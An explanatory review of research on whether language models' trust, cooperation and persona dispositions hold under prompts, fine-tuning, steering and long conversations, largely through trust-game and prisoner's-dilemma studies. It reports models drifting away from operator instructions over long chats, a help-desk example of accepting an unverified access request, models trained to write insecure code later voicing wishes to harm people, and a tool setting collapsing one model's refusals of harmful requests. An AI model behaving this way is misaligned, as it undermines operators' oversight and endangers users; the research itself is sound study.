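# How Stable Are a Language Model's Default Dispositions? Trust, Cooperation and Character under Prompts, Fine-Tuning and Long Conversations

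## What is a default disposition, and what would make it stable?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Most people encounter one as a chatbot, exchanging messages with it. A company that runs a chatbot can put instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of the conversation. Suppose the system prompt at a company help desk instructs the model to be wary of strangers. A user claims to be a colleague who has lost a password and asks for help getting into an account. The model's first reply asks for proof of identity. The conversation moves on to other things. Forty messages in, the user makes much the same request with no more proof than before, and the model accepts the user's claim.

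That case is invented, but Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) recorded something close to it in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*. They told three models (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash) to stay helpful but distant and to avoid empathic language, then fed each one the user's half of 100 scripted conversations, each 100 messages long. All three began much colder than usual and grew warmer as the conversations went on, although the instruction never changed.

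### Where defaults come from

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. Predicting a story well requires some understanding of what its characters want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a job reference, not knowing that he wants the same job. A model that had only been pre-trained finished the story with David writing a lukewarm reference. Such a model can write as David, Linda or almost anyone else, and it has no settled manner of its own.

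It can already serve as a crude assistant, though, if someone lays out the text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and lets the model write the Assistant's lines. In post-training, the second stage, developers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, to make the Assistant's replies more helpful and accurate and less harmful. Further training of this kind on an existing model is called fine-tuning, and anyone with access to the weights can do it later.

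Developers reward good answers to ordinary requests, and the rest of the Assistant's character follows from that training and from associations left by pre-training. How much money it would lend a stranger, for example, can be settled this way without anyone deciding it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes of the Assistant that "even those of us shaping it don't fully know" who it is. Marks and colleagues propose, as a rule of thumb, that training on a reply makes the Assistant more like the sort of person who would give that reply. This would explain why models trained to slip security holes into code have later expressed a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is, and it is better treated as a useful picture than as an established mechanism.

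Post-training affects social behaviour, including how models respond to a history of past play. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the pre-trained version of each of seven families of open models with its post-trained versions in games of cooperation. On average, cooperation fell more in the post-trained versions when the models could see a longer record of past play.

### A disposition as a probability

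Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, write a model's reply at round *t* as

$$r_t = f_\theta(p, h_{t-1}, u_t)$$

where θ stands for the weights, *p* for the system prompt, *h* for all the earlier messages and replies, and *u* for the message the user has just sent. The system prompt, history and new message together make up the context, which is all the text the model can read when it writes.

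In ordinary use, a model's weights do not change during a conversation. If the help-desk model treats the same request differently at the fortieth turn (a turn is one user message and the reply to it), the cause must be in the conversation history. It may be something the user wrote, something the model wrote earlier, or just the amount of text since the instruction. Software may also drop old messages to save space, which changes the text the model receives.

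Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same input can produce different replies. A disposition is therefore best written as a probability:

*p*(behaviour | weights, system prompt, history, situation)

The vertical bar means "given". For the help desk, the behaviour is asking for proof and the situation is a stranger's request for access. The researcher estimates the probability by posing the request many times, preferably in many forms, and counting how often the behaviour occurs. A default disposition is this probability when the model has no instructions on how to behave in that kind of situation.

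Philosophers have argued over a similar definition for a century. On the simplest view, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out the standard objection that a glass wrapped in packing material would survive the blow, yet most people would still call it fragile. The packing masks the fragility without removing it. In response, Manley and Wasserman defined a disposition such as fragility by the proportion of relevant cases in which the glass would break, which also lets one glass be more fragile than another. Critics reply that nobody knows how to count or weight all the possible cases. Anyone testing a language model faces a smaller version of that problem, because the estimate depends on which requests go into the test.

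Research in psychology gives a reason to keep the situation in the definition of a disposition. *Before You Say It* (2026) says decades of research suggest that human behaviour follows situation-specific patterns more than global traits. These patterns take the form "if this happens, the person does that, unless something else holds." "Trusting" may be too broad a description for a model as well. A model that accepts a stranger's account of a lost password might still send that stranger nothing in a game played for money.

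### Prompts, fine-tuning and steering

The formula shows where each method of shifting a disposition acts. A prompt changes the context. It takes almost no effort to write and anyone can remove it, but it stays at the top of the conversation while the text below it grows. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the shift needs no text in the context and applies to every word the model writes.

Steering directly changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes and generates text. The formula has no separate term for activations because the weights and the context normally determine them. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of three open models while each played hundreds of characters and while each behaved normally. They subtracted the average for the characters from the average for normal behaviour to get a direction.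 Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations at a middle layer moved the model towards its usual assistant character or away from it. The effect lasts only while someone keeps applying the change, and steering requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots do not have.

A system prompt seems to act on a model's disposition as packing material acts on a glass, which stays fragile inside it. The wary help-desk model may still be a trusting model underneath. Fine-tuning seems more like altering the glass itself. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning, prompting and steering on small open models. They concluded that fine-tuning made the new character the model's "natural" or "default" behaviour, and that it was harder to dislodge with hostile prompts than a character set by the other two methods. This is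 a reason to expect a fine-tuned disposition to outlast a prompted one in a long conversation, but not proof, because a disposition that withstands hostile prompts may still fade over forty turns of small talk.

Fine-tuning can change a behaviour that the training data never mentions. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on sets of documents that described the same uses of chatbots but gave the users different main motives. The copy trained on documents about exploitative users later sent strangers less money than the copy trained on documents about helpful ones. Each copy now has its own default, so a default is specific to a particular set of weights. When a fine-tuned model reverts, it moves towards the behaviour of the model it was trained from.

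*EigenBench* (2025) estimates how much of a model's behaviour under a prompt comes from the prompt and how much from the model. It scored 25 combinations of five models and five persona prompts (a persona is a character that a model is told or trained to express) and found that the persona accounted for 79% of the variation in scores and the underlying model for 21%. The split would differ with milder personas or a more varied set of models, but the 21% suggests that some of the underlying model's tendencies persist under a persona prompt.

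### Drift, reversion and other ways of being unstable

Drift is a change in a disposition as a conversation proceeds. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, to mean growing departure from an assigned role. The wider sense is more useful because a model with no assigned role can drift too. Reversion is the drift of a shifted disposition back towards the model's default.

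To tell reversion from other drift, researchers need to compare the prompted model with the unprompted model at the same point in the same conversation. Suppose a model with the wary prompt asks for proof in 90 of 100 test conversations at the first turn and in 50 at the fortieth, while the same model without the prompt asks in 30 both times. This is reversion, because the gap between them has shrunk from 60 points to 20. If the prompted model instead fell from 90 to 60 while the unprompted one fell from 30 to zero, both would have drifted, but the prompt would still make a difference of 60 points. Reani and colleagues made this comparison by scoring each reply against the same model's uninstructed reply to the same message. The distance shrank for the cold persona in all three models, so the warming was reversion, not just random drift.

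Stability over turns is separate from stability over wordings, which is whether a disposition stays the same when the situation is described differently. Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same number leaves the game unchanged in theory, but *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that the size of the payoffs affected how much models cooperated, by an amount that depended on the model and the language of the prompt. Such results make drift harder to measure, because forty turns of conversation also change the text around a question. A model that reacts to trivial rewording will seem to drift for reasons that have little to do with the conversation's length.

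Stability across versions also matters to a company that upgrades its model, because a disposition could hold for a hundred turns and disappear with the next release. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) followed several developers' models through successive releases and found that cooperation fell sharply among OpenAI's small models while it rose among Google's.

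### Two games

Much of the evidence on trust and cooperation comes from two games that economists devised for people. In the trust game, one player starts with $10 and decides how much to send to a partner. The experimenter triples that amount, and the partner decides how much to give back. Suppose the player sends $6 and the partner returns $9 of the resulting $18. The sender ends with $13 ($4 kept plus $9 returned) and the partner with $9, so their combined money has grown from $10 to $22.

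The sender comes out ahead whenever the partner returns more than a third of the tripled money. Nothing obliges the partner to return any of it, so a sender who expects pure self-interest should send nothing. People mostly do not play that way. In the original experiment by Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, which EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* summarises, 30 of 32 senders parted with something, and the average was $5.16. (Partners in that version also began with $10.)

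The amount sent is an imperfect measure of trust, since a generous player might send money without expecting any back. Kumar and colleagues therefore also used a version of the game in which the partner cannot return anything, and they separately asked the models how much they expected to receive.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 3 points each, and if both defect they get 1 each. When only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player therefore scores more by defecting, whether the other cooperates (5 points instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0).

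Repeating the game can make cooperation the higher-scoring choice. Over ten rounds, two players who always cooperate earn 30 points each, and two who always defect earn 10 each. If one player always defects and the other cooperates in the first round, then retaliates in every later round, the defector earns 5 + (9 × 1) = 14. Retaliation is possible because each player sees the earlier moves. For a language model, those moves are text in the context, so they are part of the history term in the formula.

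### When a change is the right response

Suppose a model cooperates for five rounds, meets five defections in a row and stops cooperating. Its behaviour has changed, but its disposition may not have if its rule throughout was to cooperate with partners who cooperate.

Affonso's figures show how large this effect can be. In repeated cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. Against a partner who defected at random in half the rounds, those two rates would give overall cooperation of about 49%. An observer who tracked only the overall rate would see it halve when a loyal partner gave way to an erratic one, and might report drift where both conditional rates had stayed put. (The rates come from a single trial per game and opponent, so the decimals mean little.)

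The same distinction applies to the help-desk case. If the user had produced a valid staff number at turn 20, relaxing by turn 40 would be good judgement. The user offered nothing, so the lapse looks like reversion, though we can't be sure from a single conversation. A better test would use two prewritten forty-turn conversations, one with real evidence of the user's identity and the other with only chat about the weather, and follow each with the same request. A model with a sound conditional disposition would relax only after the evidence.

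Real responses to evidence are often messier than either description. Kumar and colleagues showed their fine-tuned models records of a partner who had exploited other people. After seeing three such exchanges, the copy trained on helpful users sent nothing. After seeing ten, it sent $4.30 on average, which is hard to defend as learning from experience because the longer record was, if anything, worse.

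Other cases are open to argument. Liu and colleagues used a game in which players pay into a shared pot that grows and is then split equally, and told the models that the current round was the last. Keeping one's money in that round earns more whatever the others did before, so a player who cares only about payoffs should ignore the past. Showing the post-trained models past records still lowered their average contributions by 12 to 16 percentage points, with wide variation between model families. A strict game theorist would call that an error, but many people would also refuse to pay in alongside partners who had let them down, and would think it fair. Whether the change counts as drift depends on which rule the model should have followed, and the experimenter has to decide that before looking at the results.

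## How trusting and cooperative are models by default?

The largest set of measurements comes from Affonso, who had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games and recorded 826,990 decisions. The models had no system prompt. In each round, a model received one message containing the rules in words, every earlier move and payoff, and the total number of rounds. It then chose between two options with arbitrary names such as J and F. The letters varied from trial to trial so that a preference for one letter would not be mistaken for a preference for cooperation.

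Ten of the games tested cooperation. They included four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three games of paying into a shared pot, and more unusual games, such as one in which players decide whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only when uncrowded. Averaged over the ten games, cooperation ranged from 1.5% of choices for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The models differed much less in other kinds of game. Scores for coordination, where players mostly gain by making matching choices, ran from 0.62 to 0.85. Scores for strategic depth, which covers puzzles such as guessing two-thirds of everyone's average guess, ran from 0.54 to 0.90. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth, compared with about 0.5 for the cooperation rates in Affonso's supplement. We therefore can't tell much about whether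 a model will cooperate from how competently it plays games.

Cooperation rates differed partly because the models played different partners. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other as well as fixed rules such as "copy your partner's last move". Nine more expensive models, including Opus 4.6, played only the fixed rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 was in the cheaper group and cooperated 39.8% of the time, which Affonso takes as a sign that Anthropic's more capable models cooperate more. But Haiku's partners had cooperated in about 50% of the preceding rounds, and Opus's partners in about 72%. If both models had faced Haiku's mix of partners, and had responded to cooperation and defection at the same rates as before, Opus would have cooperated about 49% of the time and Haiku about 37%, which is less than half the original gap. GPT-5 Nano's last place is less likely to be due to its partners,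 because it cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its partner had cooperated.

### Changes between generations

The comparisons among OpenAI's small models and Google's Flash models are cleaner, since all of them faced the same pool of opponents. Among OpenAI's Mini models, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini. Among the Nano models, it fell from 15.1% to 1.5%. Affonso's headline 33-fold decline compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, but the decline from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini is eightfold. Cooperation rose among Google's Flash models, from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% in Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% in Gemini 3.

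Neither trend holds for the larger models. GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7% of the time, GPT-5.3 23.0% and GPT-5.4 48.4%. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56.2% of the time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro only 35.7%. The estimates for these models are uncertain by about 10 points either way, too little to explain the bigger changes between versions.

Affonso compares these rates with a human average of about 37%, but that figure comes from prisoner's dilemmas played once, and people cooperate more with a partner they will meet again. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) cites an experiment in which people cooperated 56.1% of the time over 100 rounds with the same partner and 28.5% of the time when the partner kept changing. Only the four larger Claude models clearly exceeded the 56.1% rate, and they had the friendlier opponents. The payoffs and the number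 of rounds also differed between the experiments, so the comparison is rough.

### The last round

When players know how many rounds there will be, game theory predicts that two purely self-interested players will never cooperate. In round 10 of 10, each player does better by defecting, because the partner has no later round in which to retaliate. Both players can see this in advance, so they know that nothing they do in round 9 will affect round 10, and they have no reason to cooperate in round 9 either. The same argument, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round. In practice, people do cooperate, although their cooperation usually falls to between 10% and 20% by the final round.

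The models' round-by-round cooperation rates, in per cent, show how differently they treated the end of the game:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 70.8 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 69.0 | 74.6 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 68.9 | 75.6 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 66.7 | 73.6 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
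| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 66.2 | 57.4 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 67.2 | 65.6 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 44.6 | 41.1 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.8 | 18.5 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Three of the Claude models kept cooperating to the end in most games. The newer Gemini models cooperated for nine rounds and then always defected, and GPT-4.1 did almost the same. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly defected from the start. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits none of these patterns well, since its cooperation roughly halved in the last round.

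Two models with similar averages can therefore pose different risks. A partner who judged Gemini 3 Pro by its first nine rounds would badly mispredict the tenth. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. The newer models it tested (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) ranged from sustained cooperation to systematic defection in the last round, so the split is not unique to Affonso's prompt.

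It is less clear why some Claude models keep cooperating. Affonso suggests that they value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that their written reasoning still mentions fairness in round 10. Or they may simply not apply backward induction, which the experiment cannot rule out. Opus 4.6's results are consistent with it treating the last round like any other. If it responded to its partner's previous move as it did in the rest of the game, it would cooperate 57% of the time in round 10, provided that about 59% of its partners had cooperated in round 9.

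A game played only once is a better test of whether a model values cooperation for itself, because the model can't be reciprocating earlier cooperation or encouraging it in later rounds. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Eight of them defected essentially every time, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, sometimes cooperated. Each setting had just ten samples, and the study didn't include Opus or Sonnet. But Gemini 3 Flash had cooperated in more than half of its choices in Affonso's repeated games, so that model, at least, tends to cooperate with a partner it will meet again but not with a stranger it will play only once.

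### Responding to a partner

Like Opus 4.6, many of the more cooperative models return cooperation and punish defection. GPT-5.4 cooperated 64.8% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.8% after its partner defected. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 83.6% and 0.3%. Llama 3.3 70B did the reverse, cooperating more often after defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%). That would be a strange preference, and Affonso could not tell whether the pattern came from the model's reasoning or was a side effect of training.

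Affonso calls the second figure in each pair "forgiveness" and labels the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders because theirs is below 3%. The measure doesn't support that label. A player who always copies the partner's last move scores zero for forgiveness, because it never cooperates straight after a defection, yet it cooperates again as soon as the partner does. A player with a grudge would keep defecting after the partner had gone back to cooperating, and detecting that requires looking at two or more earlier moves. Some of the differences are also tiny. Gemini 3 Pro's 2.8% means it cooperated after a defection about five times out of 181, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, which isn't labelled a grudge-holder, did so about nine times out of 222.

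### Do these results amount to personalities?

Affonso describes the profiles as "strategic personalities", meaning coherent dispositions that a model brings to its dealings with others. The results partly support this idea. The Claude models scored high on both cooperation and trust, and GPT-5 Nano scored low on both. But Llama 3.3 70B cooperated only 19.9% of the time, even though its trust score of 0.59 was close to the highest of any model (0.66, for Claude Opus 4.5). How much a model demanded in bargaining also had no clear relation to how much it cooperated. Results varied widely within each model too. Across Opus 4.6's 72 cooperation trials, the standard deviation was about 34 percentage points, which reflects how much its cooperation depended on the game and the opponent.

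Every model saw only one prompt format, so the experiment cannot show whether a profile would hold if the prompt were reworded. Affonso had planned versions with cover stories, different goals and personality instructions but did not run them at scale. The experiment also cannot show what happens over a long relationship, because most games lasted ten rounds and none more than twenty, and the models could see the whole history.

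That length matters. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, ran games of up to 500 rounds between copies of the same model and varied how many past rounds the copies could see. They tested seven open models in four games, which makes 28 combinations, and cooperation fell as the visible history grew in 18 of them. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of its prisoner's dilemma choices when it could see two past rounds and 20.6% when it could see 80. The other ten combinations stayed at 95% or higher throughout. A model in a ten-round game never sees more than nine past rounds, so Affonso's design would miss any decline that sets in later. (The prompts in the longer games told models to aim for long-term reward and reason step by step, so these were not pure defaults either.)

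Some of the low scores may also reflect confusion. de Melo and colleagues added a "harmony game", in which cooperating pays more whatever the partner does, so a player who understands the payoffs has no reason to defect. The newer models cooperated almost every time, but the older ones (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) did not do so reliably, which suggests that they may also have misread the prisoner's dilemma when they defected in it.

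"Personality" is a reasonable name for what Affonso found if it means a pattern in one version of a model, in short games, with one prompt wording. The pattern can change completely between versions. None of these experiments includes a model released since mid-2026, and OpenAI's and Google's models have changed so much that it would be unwise to assume newer models behave like their predecessors.

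### How much do models trust?

Researchers have been giving language models the trust game for longer, though much of that work tested models that have since been replaced. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could stand in for people in social science experiments. They gave each model 53 invented identities, with names, ages and jobs, and asked how much of $10 it would send as each one. GPT-4 sent $6.9 on average, close to the $6.0 that people sent in an earlier study.

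The similarity is partly misleading, because most of what looked like trust in GPT-4 was closer to generosity. When the partner could not return anything, people sent $3.6, while GPT-4 still sent $6.3. The prospect of getting money back therefore added $2.4 to what people sent but only $0.6 to what GPT-4 sent.

The invented identities probably raised the amounts too. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard between November 2023 and January 2024 without giving them identities. In a game played once, the chatbots' opening moves resembled those of human players, and ChatGPT-4 sent much less than GPT-4 had with its invented identities. When told to be unselfish, ChatGPT-4 sent amounts closer to those GPT-4 had sent.

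Repeating the game exposed larger differences between models and people. With six rounds ahead, sending more at the start makes sense because it can begin a profitable relationship. ChatGPT-4 and Claude exchanged more in the repeated game, but Bard did not. Ou and colleagues also found that the chatbots' reactions to a partner's earlier moves looked random, with no pattern that held across runs. Xie and colleagues had reported steadier behaviour from GPT-4, whose amounts changed smoothly from round to round in all 16 of their repeated games. The results may differ because Ou and colleagues asked each chatbot to play both sides of several games in one query, which is closer to writing a script than to answering a real partner.

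In *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan, 2025), models played the sender for ten rounds against a simpler partner, a program that always returned the same share of what it received: nothing, half or all. A sender facing the program that returned half could turn $100 into $150 by sending everything each time. When told to maximise profit, OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini ended with about $100 on average, which is what a player earns by sending nothing. DeepSeek-R1 ended with about $135.

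The transcripts suggest why. In one, o1-mini treated the game as if it had a single round, concluded that the partner would keep everything and sent nothing. A sender that does this can't learn that its partner is reliable. DeepSeek-R1 considered the same argument but first tested the partner with a small amount. These behaviors are not pure defaults, because the prompt set the goal, and changing the goal had a large effect. When told to seek risk, o3-mini kept sending its money to the program that returned nothing and finished with almost none. When told to be helpful, it did about as well as DeepSeek-R1 with the reliable partners.

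*When Agents Lie* (2026) compares two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, each playing in groups of its own copies. Opus gave its partners higher average trust scores in five of six games, the exception being one where someone has to volunteer to take a loss for the group. This matches the gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in Affonso's trust games, although system prompts and training can greatly change how trusting any of these models is.

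### Recovering what a model expects

Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, tried to measure the share of the money that a model predicts people will return when it has no information about them, rather than the amount the model sends. They call this predicted share the model's trustworthiness prior. The answer to a single direct question might depend heavily on the wording, so they repeatedly fed the model's answers back to it.

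Yan and colleagues first showed the model five past transactions, in which the partners received $75 in total and returned some share of it. The model then predicted what share a new partner would return. A program used that prediction to simulate five new transactions, which replaced the old ones, and the model predicted again. This cycle repeated 30 times. The researchers ran the whole process 30 times from each of nine starting shares between 10% and 90%.

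The answers drift towards the prior because every prediction blends the evidence with what the model already expected. For an ideal reasoner, the prediction would be

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\alpha + \text{dollars returned}}{\alpha + \beta + \text{dollars received}}$$

where α and β act like imaginary dollars that the reasoner has already seen people return and keep. Suppose α is 10 and β is 15, so that the reasoner expects a return of 40%. If the first five partners return 90% of their $75, which is $67.50, the prediction is 77.5/100, or 77.5%. Transactions simulated at that rate lead on average to a prediction of about 68%, then 61%, and after ten cycles the average is about 43%. The starting evidence washes out and the expectation remains. The average is more dependable than the spread, however. A reasoner who always reports its average belief, as the prompt asks, will produce answers that vary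 less than its real uncertainty would justify.

The expected returns of all 20 models stabilized, usually within 20 cycles. In human experiments, partners return an average of 37.2% of the money they receive, just above the third needed for the sender to break even. GPT-4.1's expected returns came closest to the human pattern, while those of GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast were below the human average. Some models, including Qwen2.5-72B, had two peaks, as if partners were either generous or selfish.

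Yan and colleagues checked the recovered prior by using it to predict how much GPT-4.1 itself would return when it played the partner. The typical error was 0.119, compared with 0.161 for a prior that treated every share as equally likely. The human pattern did nearly as well, at 0.127, so the check shows that the recovered prior is sensible but not that it is specific to the model. The prompt also asked the model to imagine being a researcher who predicts other people's behaviour, which is quite different from risking its own money.

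The expectations changed with the description of the sender. GPT-4.1's average ranged from 29.8% to 44.7% across senders such as a doctor, an AI and various public figures. Describing the sender as warm mattered far more than describing them as competent. The method assumes that a model has one stable prior, but Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the prior might vary with the situation.

### Wording and messages

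Small additions to a prompt can reverse a model's choice. Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar their decisions were to their partner's, as a percentage. Six of them always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, with most of the change complete by 80%. Cooperating at high similarity is arguably reasonable, because a partner who is nearly certain to make the same choice will probably cooperate if the model does. But three of the models also cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed and was unavailable, which gave them no such reason.

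Partners' facial expressions also affected cooperation. De Melo and colleagues showed older models a picture of the partner's expression after each round. The models cooperated about 55% of the time with partners whose expressions suggested a wish to cooperate and 44% with partners who seemed pleased to exploit them. Newer models relied more on the partner's reputation and moves.

A model's default can depend heavily on the experimental set-up. Gao and Raffo found that Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, cooperated in every one of 100 rounds, whether its partner stayed the same or kept changing. Their prompt called the options Blue and Yellow and told the model to act as a human. In Lorè and Heydari (2026), *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, the same model swung sharply between cooperation and defection from round to round. The wording may explain the difference, but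 the payoffs and other settings may have differed too. Either experiment alone would have given a misleading picture of the model's default.

Lorè and Heydari tested whether letting players talk would reduce such swings. They ran ten-round prisoner's dilemmas between copies of four small models (7 to 9 billion weights each), in a neutral setting and five others, such as business and international relations. In half of the experiments, each player sent one sentence before every move. Sending a message did not lower a player's score, and players did not have to do what they said. To measure stability, Lorè and Heydari plotted the average cooperation rate in each round, drew a smooth curve through the ten points and calculated how far the points typically lay from the curve.

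Messages made play significantly smoother in 17 of the 24 combinations of model and setting. The improvement was largest for the most erratic models. For Qwen 2.5 7B in the business setting, the typical distance from the curve fell from 0.41 to less than 0.01, where the maximum is 1. However, when the researchers removed the randomness from the models' word choice, Falcon 3 7B and Gemma 2 9B played perfectly smoothly in the "social" setting without messages and less smoothly with them. It is unknown whether larger models would respond the same way.

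Play can also be smooth while the disposition changes. A group of models whose cooperation fell steadily from 100% to zero over ten rounds would lie close to its curve and count as stable, even though its behaviour had reversed.

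## How is stability over a conversation tested, and do single-turn tests predict it?

To test whether a disposition lasts, a researcher has to measure it early in a conversation and again later with the same kind of question. Experiments differ mostly in who writes the conversation in between.

### Live and scripted conversations

The most realistic test is to have the model hold a conversation. Human volunteers are slow and expensive, so researchers usually have a second language model play the user. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models this way, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers told each model to play a person with strong, moderate or weak symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), or gave it no character. The model then talked for 18 turns with a partner instructed to listen, ask simple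 questions and not give opinions. After turns 6, 12 and 18, the model filled in a standard ADHD questionnaire about itself. Three LLM judges (language models that score another model's replies) read the conversation so far and filled in the observer's version of the questionnaire.

The partner in this test was neutral because one that argued or flattered might have pushed the model one way or the other. The choice of partner can still affect the results. In *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026), one model played a person seeking advice and another played the adviser. When GPT-4o-mini played both parts, different conversations by the same character were close in meaning, with an average distance of 0.09. When DeepSeek-V3.2 was the adviser, the distance rose to 0.34. A live test therefore measures a pair of models, and a disposition that holds with one partner may not hold with another.

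The way the test software stores a conversation between two models can also affect drift. Each message is one model's output and the other's input, so a single transcript with fixed labels may not make clear to a model which speaker it is. Luo and Laban relabelled the history from each model's point of view before every reply. Drift fell with all three models they tested, and human checkers no longer found cases of one model echoing the other. Some of the drift in experiments with paired models may therefore come from the test software.

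A simpler option is to write the user's messages in advance and let the model write its own replies, as Reani and colleagues did. Every model then gets the same user messages, but those messages can't adapt to the model's replies. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety*, point out that a script can stop making sense when a reply takes the conversation in an unexpected direction. To check for this, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) ran 18 of the scripts from *DistressBench*, their test of how models respond to people in crisis, with four models and required at least 90% of the user's messages to remain plausible. Most of their scripts had three user messages, and keeping a script plausible for 100 is much harder.

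### Frozen histories and repeated questions

By turn 20 of a live conversation, each model has a different history, so if one is more trusting, the reason may be something it happened to write at turn 7. Researchers can remove this difference with a frozen history, which is a whole conversation written beforehand, including the model's side, and placed before the test question. They can then ask the question hundreds of times after the same history, or edit one message and see whether the answer changes. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used such histories to test personas over 100 rounds.

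*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on conversations with up to eight user messages. An older version of GPT-4 wrote the earlier assistant replies, and each model answered only the last message. The main weakness of this method is that a model reads another model's words as its own. If the history shows the assistant accepting everything a user claims, a model that usually questions such claims may continue in the same style, although it would never have written those replies. Fixed histories also leave out drift that builds on itself, where one slightly warmer reply makes the next one warmer still. In *TURNWISE*, using a weaker model for the earlier replies changed the scores but usually not the ranking of the models.

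Researchers can also test whether a model's beliefs change by asking it a question, giving it a task such as reading or debating, and then asking the question again. They also need a second group of conversations with an unrelated task of the same length, to tell whether the content of the task changed the answer or any text of that length would have done so. The model may also repeat its first answer just to be consistent, which researchers can avoid by asking the question the first time in a separate copy of the conversation.

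### Games and activations

In a repeated game, every round measures the model's behaviour and adds to the history. The choices are numbers or single letters, so nobody has to judge them. It is harder to tell drift from a sensible response to the partner's moves. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, dealt with part of this problem by having the partner in a trust game follow a fixed rule, so a change in the model's behaviour can't be a response to a change in the partner's strategy. The model may still be learning the rule, though, so the best evidence of drift is a changed response to the same recent moves. Games also provide little evidence about ordinary chat, because a list of 20 past payments is very different from 20 turns of conversation.

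A researcher with access to a model's weights can examine its activations instead of its replies. This can detect a change before it appears in the text, but behaviour can also change while the measured activations stay fairly steady. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, sent eight open models the same harmful requests in ordinary chat and in a setting where the models could use software tools. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of them in chat and 10% when it had tools and instructions to use them. Yet a direction in its activations that separated harmful from harmless requests in chat still worked fairly well with tools, ranking a harmful request above a harmless one 81% of the time. The model still represented the requests as harmful, but this rarely led to a refusal, so a researcher tracking only that direction would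 have missed most of the change.

### Scoring drift by the distance between answers

When the replies are free text, the researcher needs some way to turn them into numbers. Luo and Laban asked each character the same questions about its worries, feelings and motives before the conversation and at intervals during it. They converted the answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The drift score at turn *t* is

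$$\text{drift}_t = 1 - \cos\big(E(A_0),\, E(A_t)\big)$$

where *A*₀ is the answer before the conversation, *A*ₜ is the answer at turn *t*, and *E* is the embedding. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so identical answers score zero.

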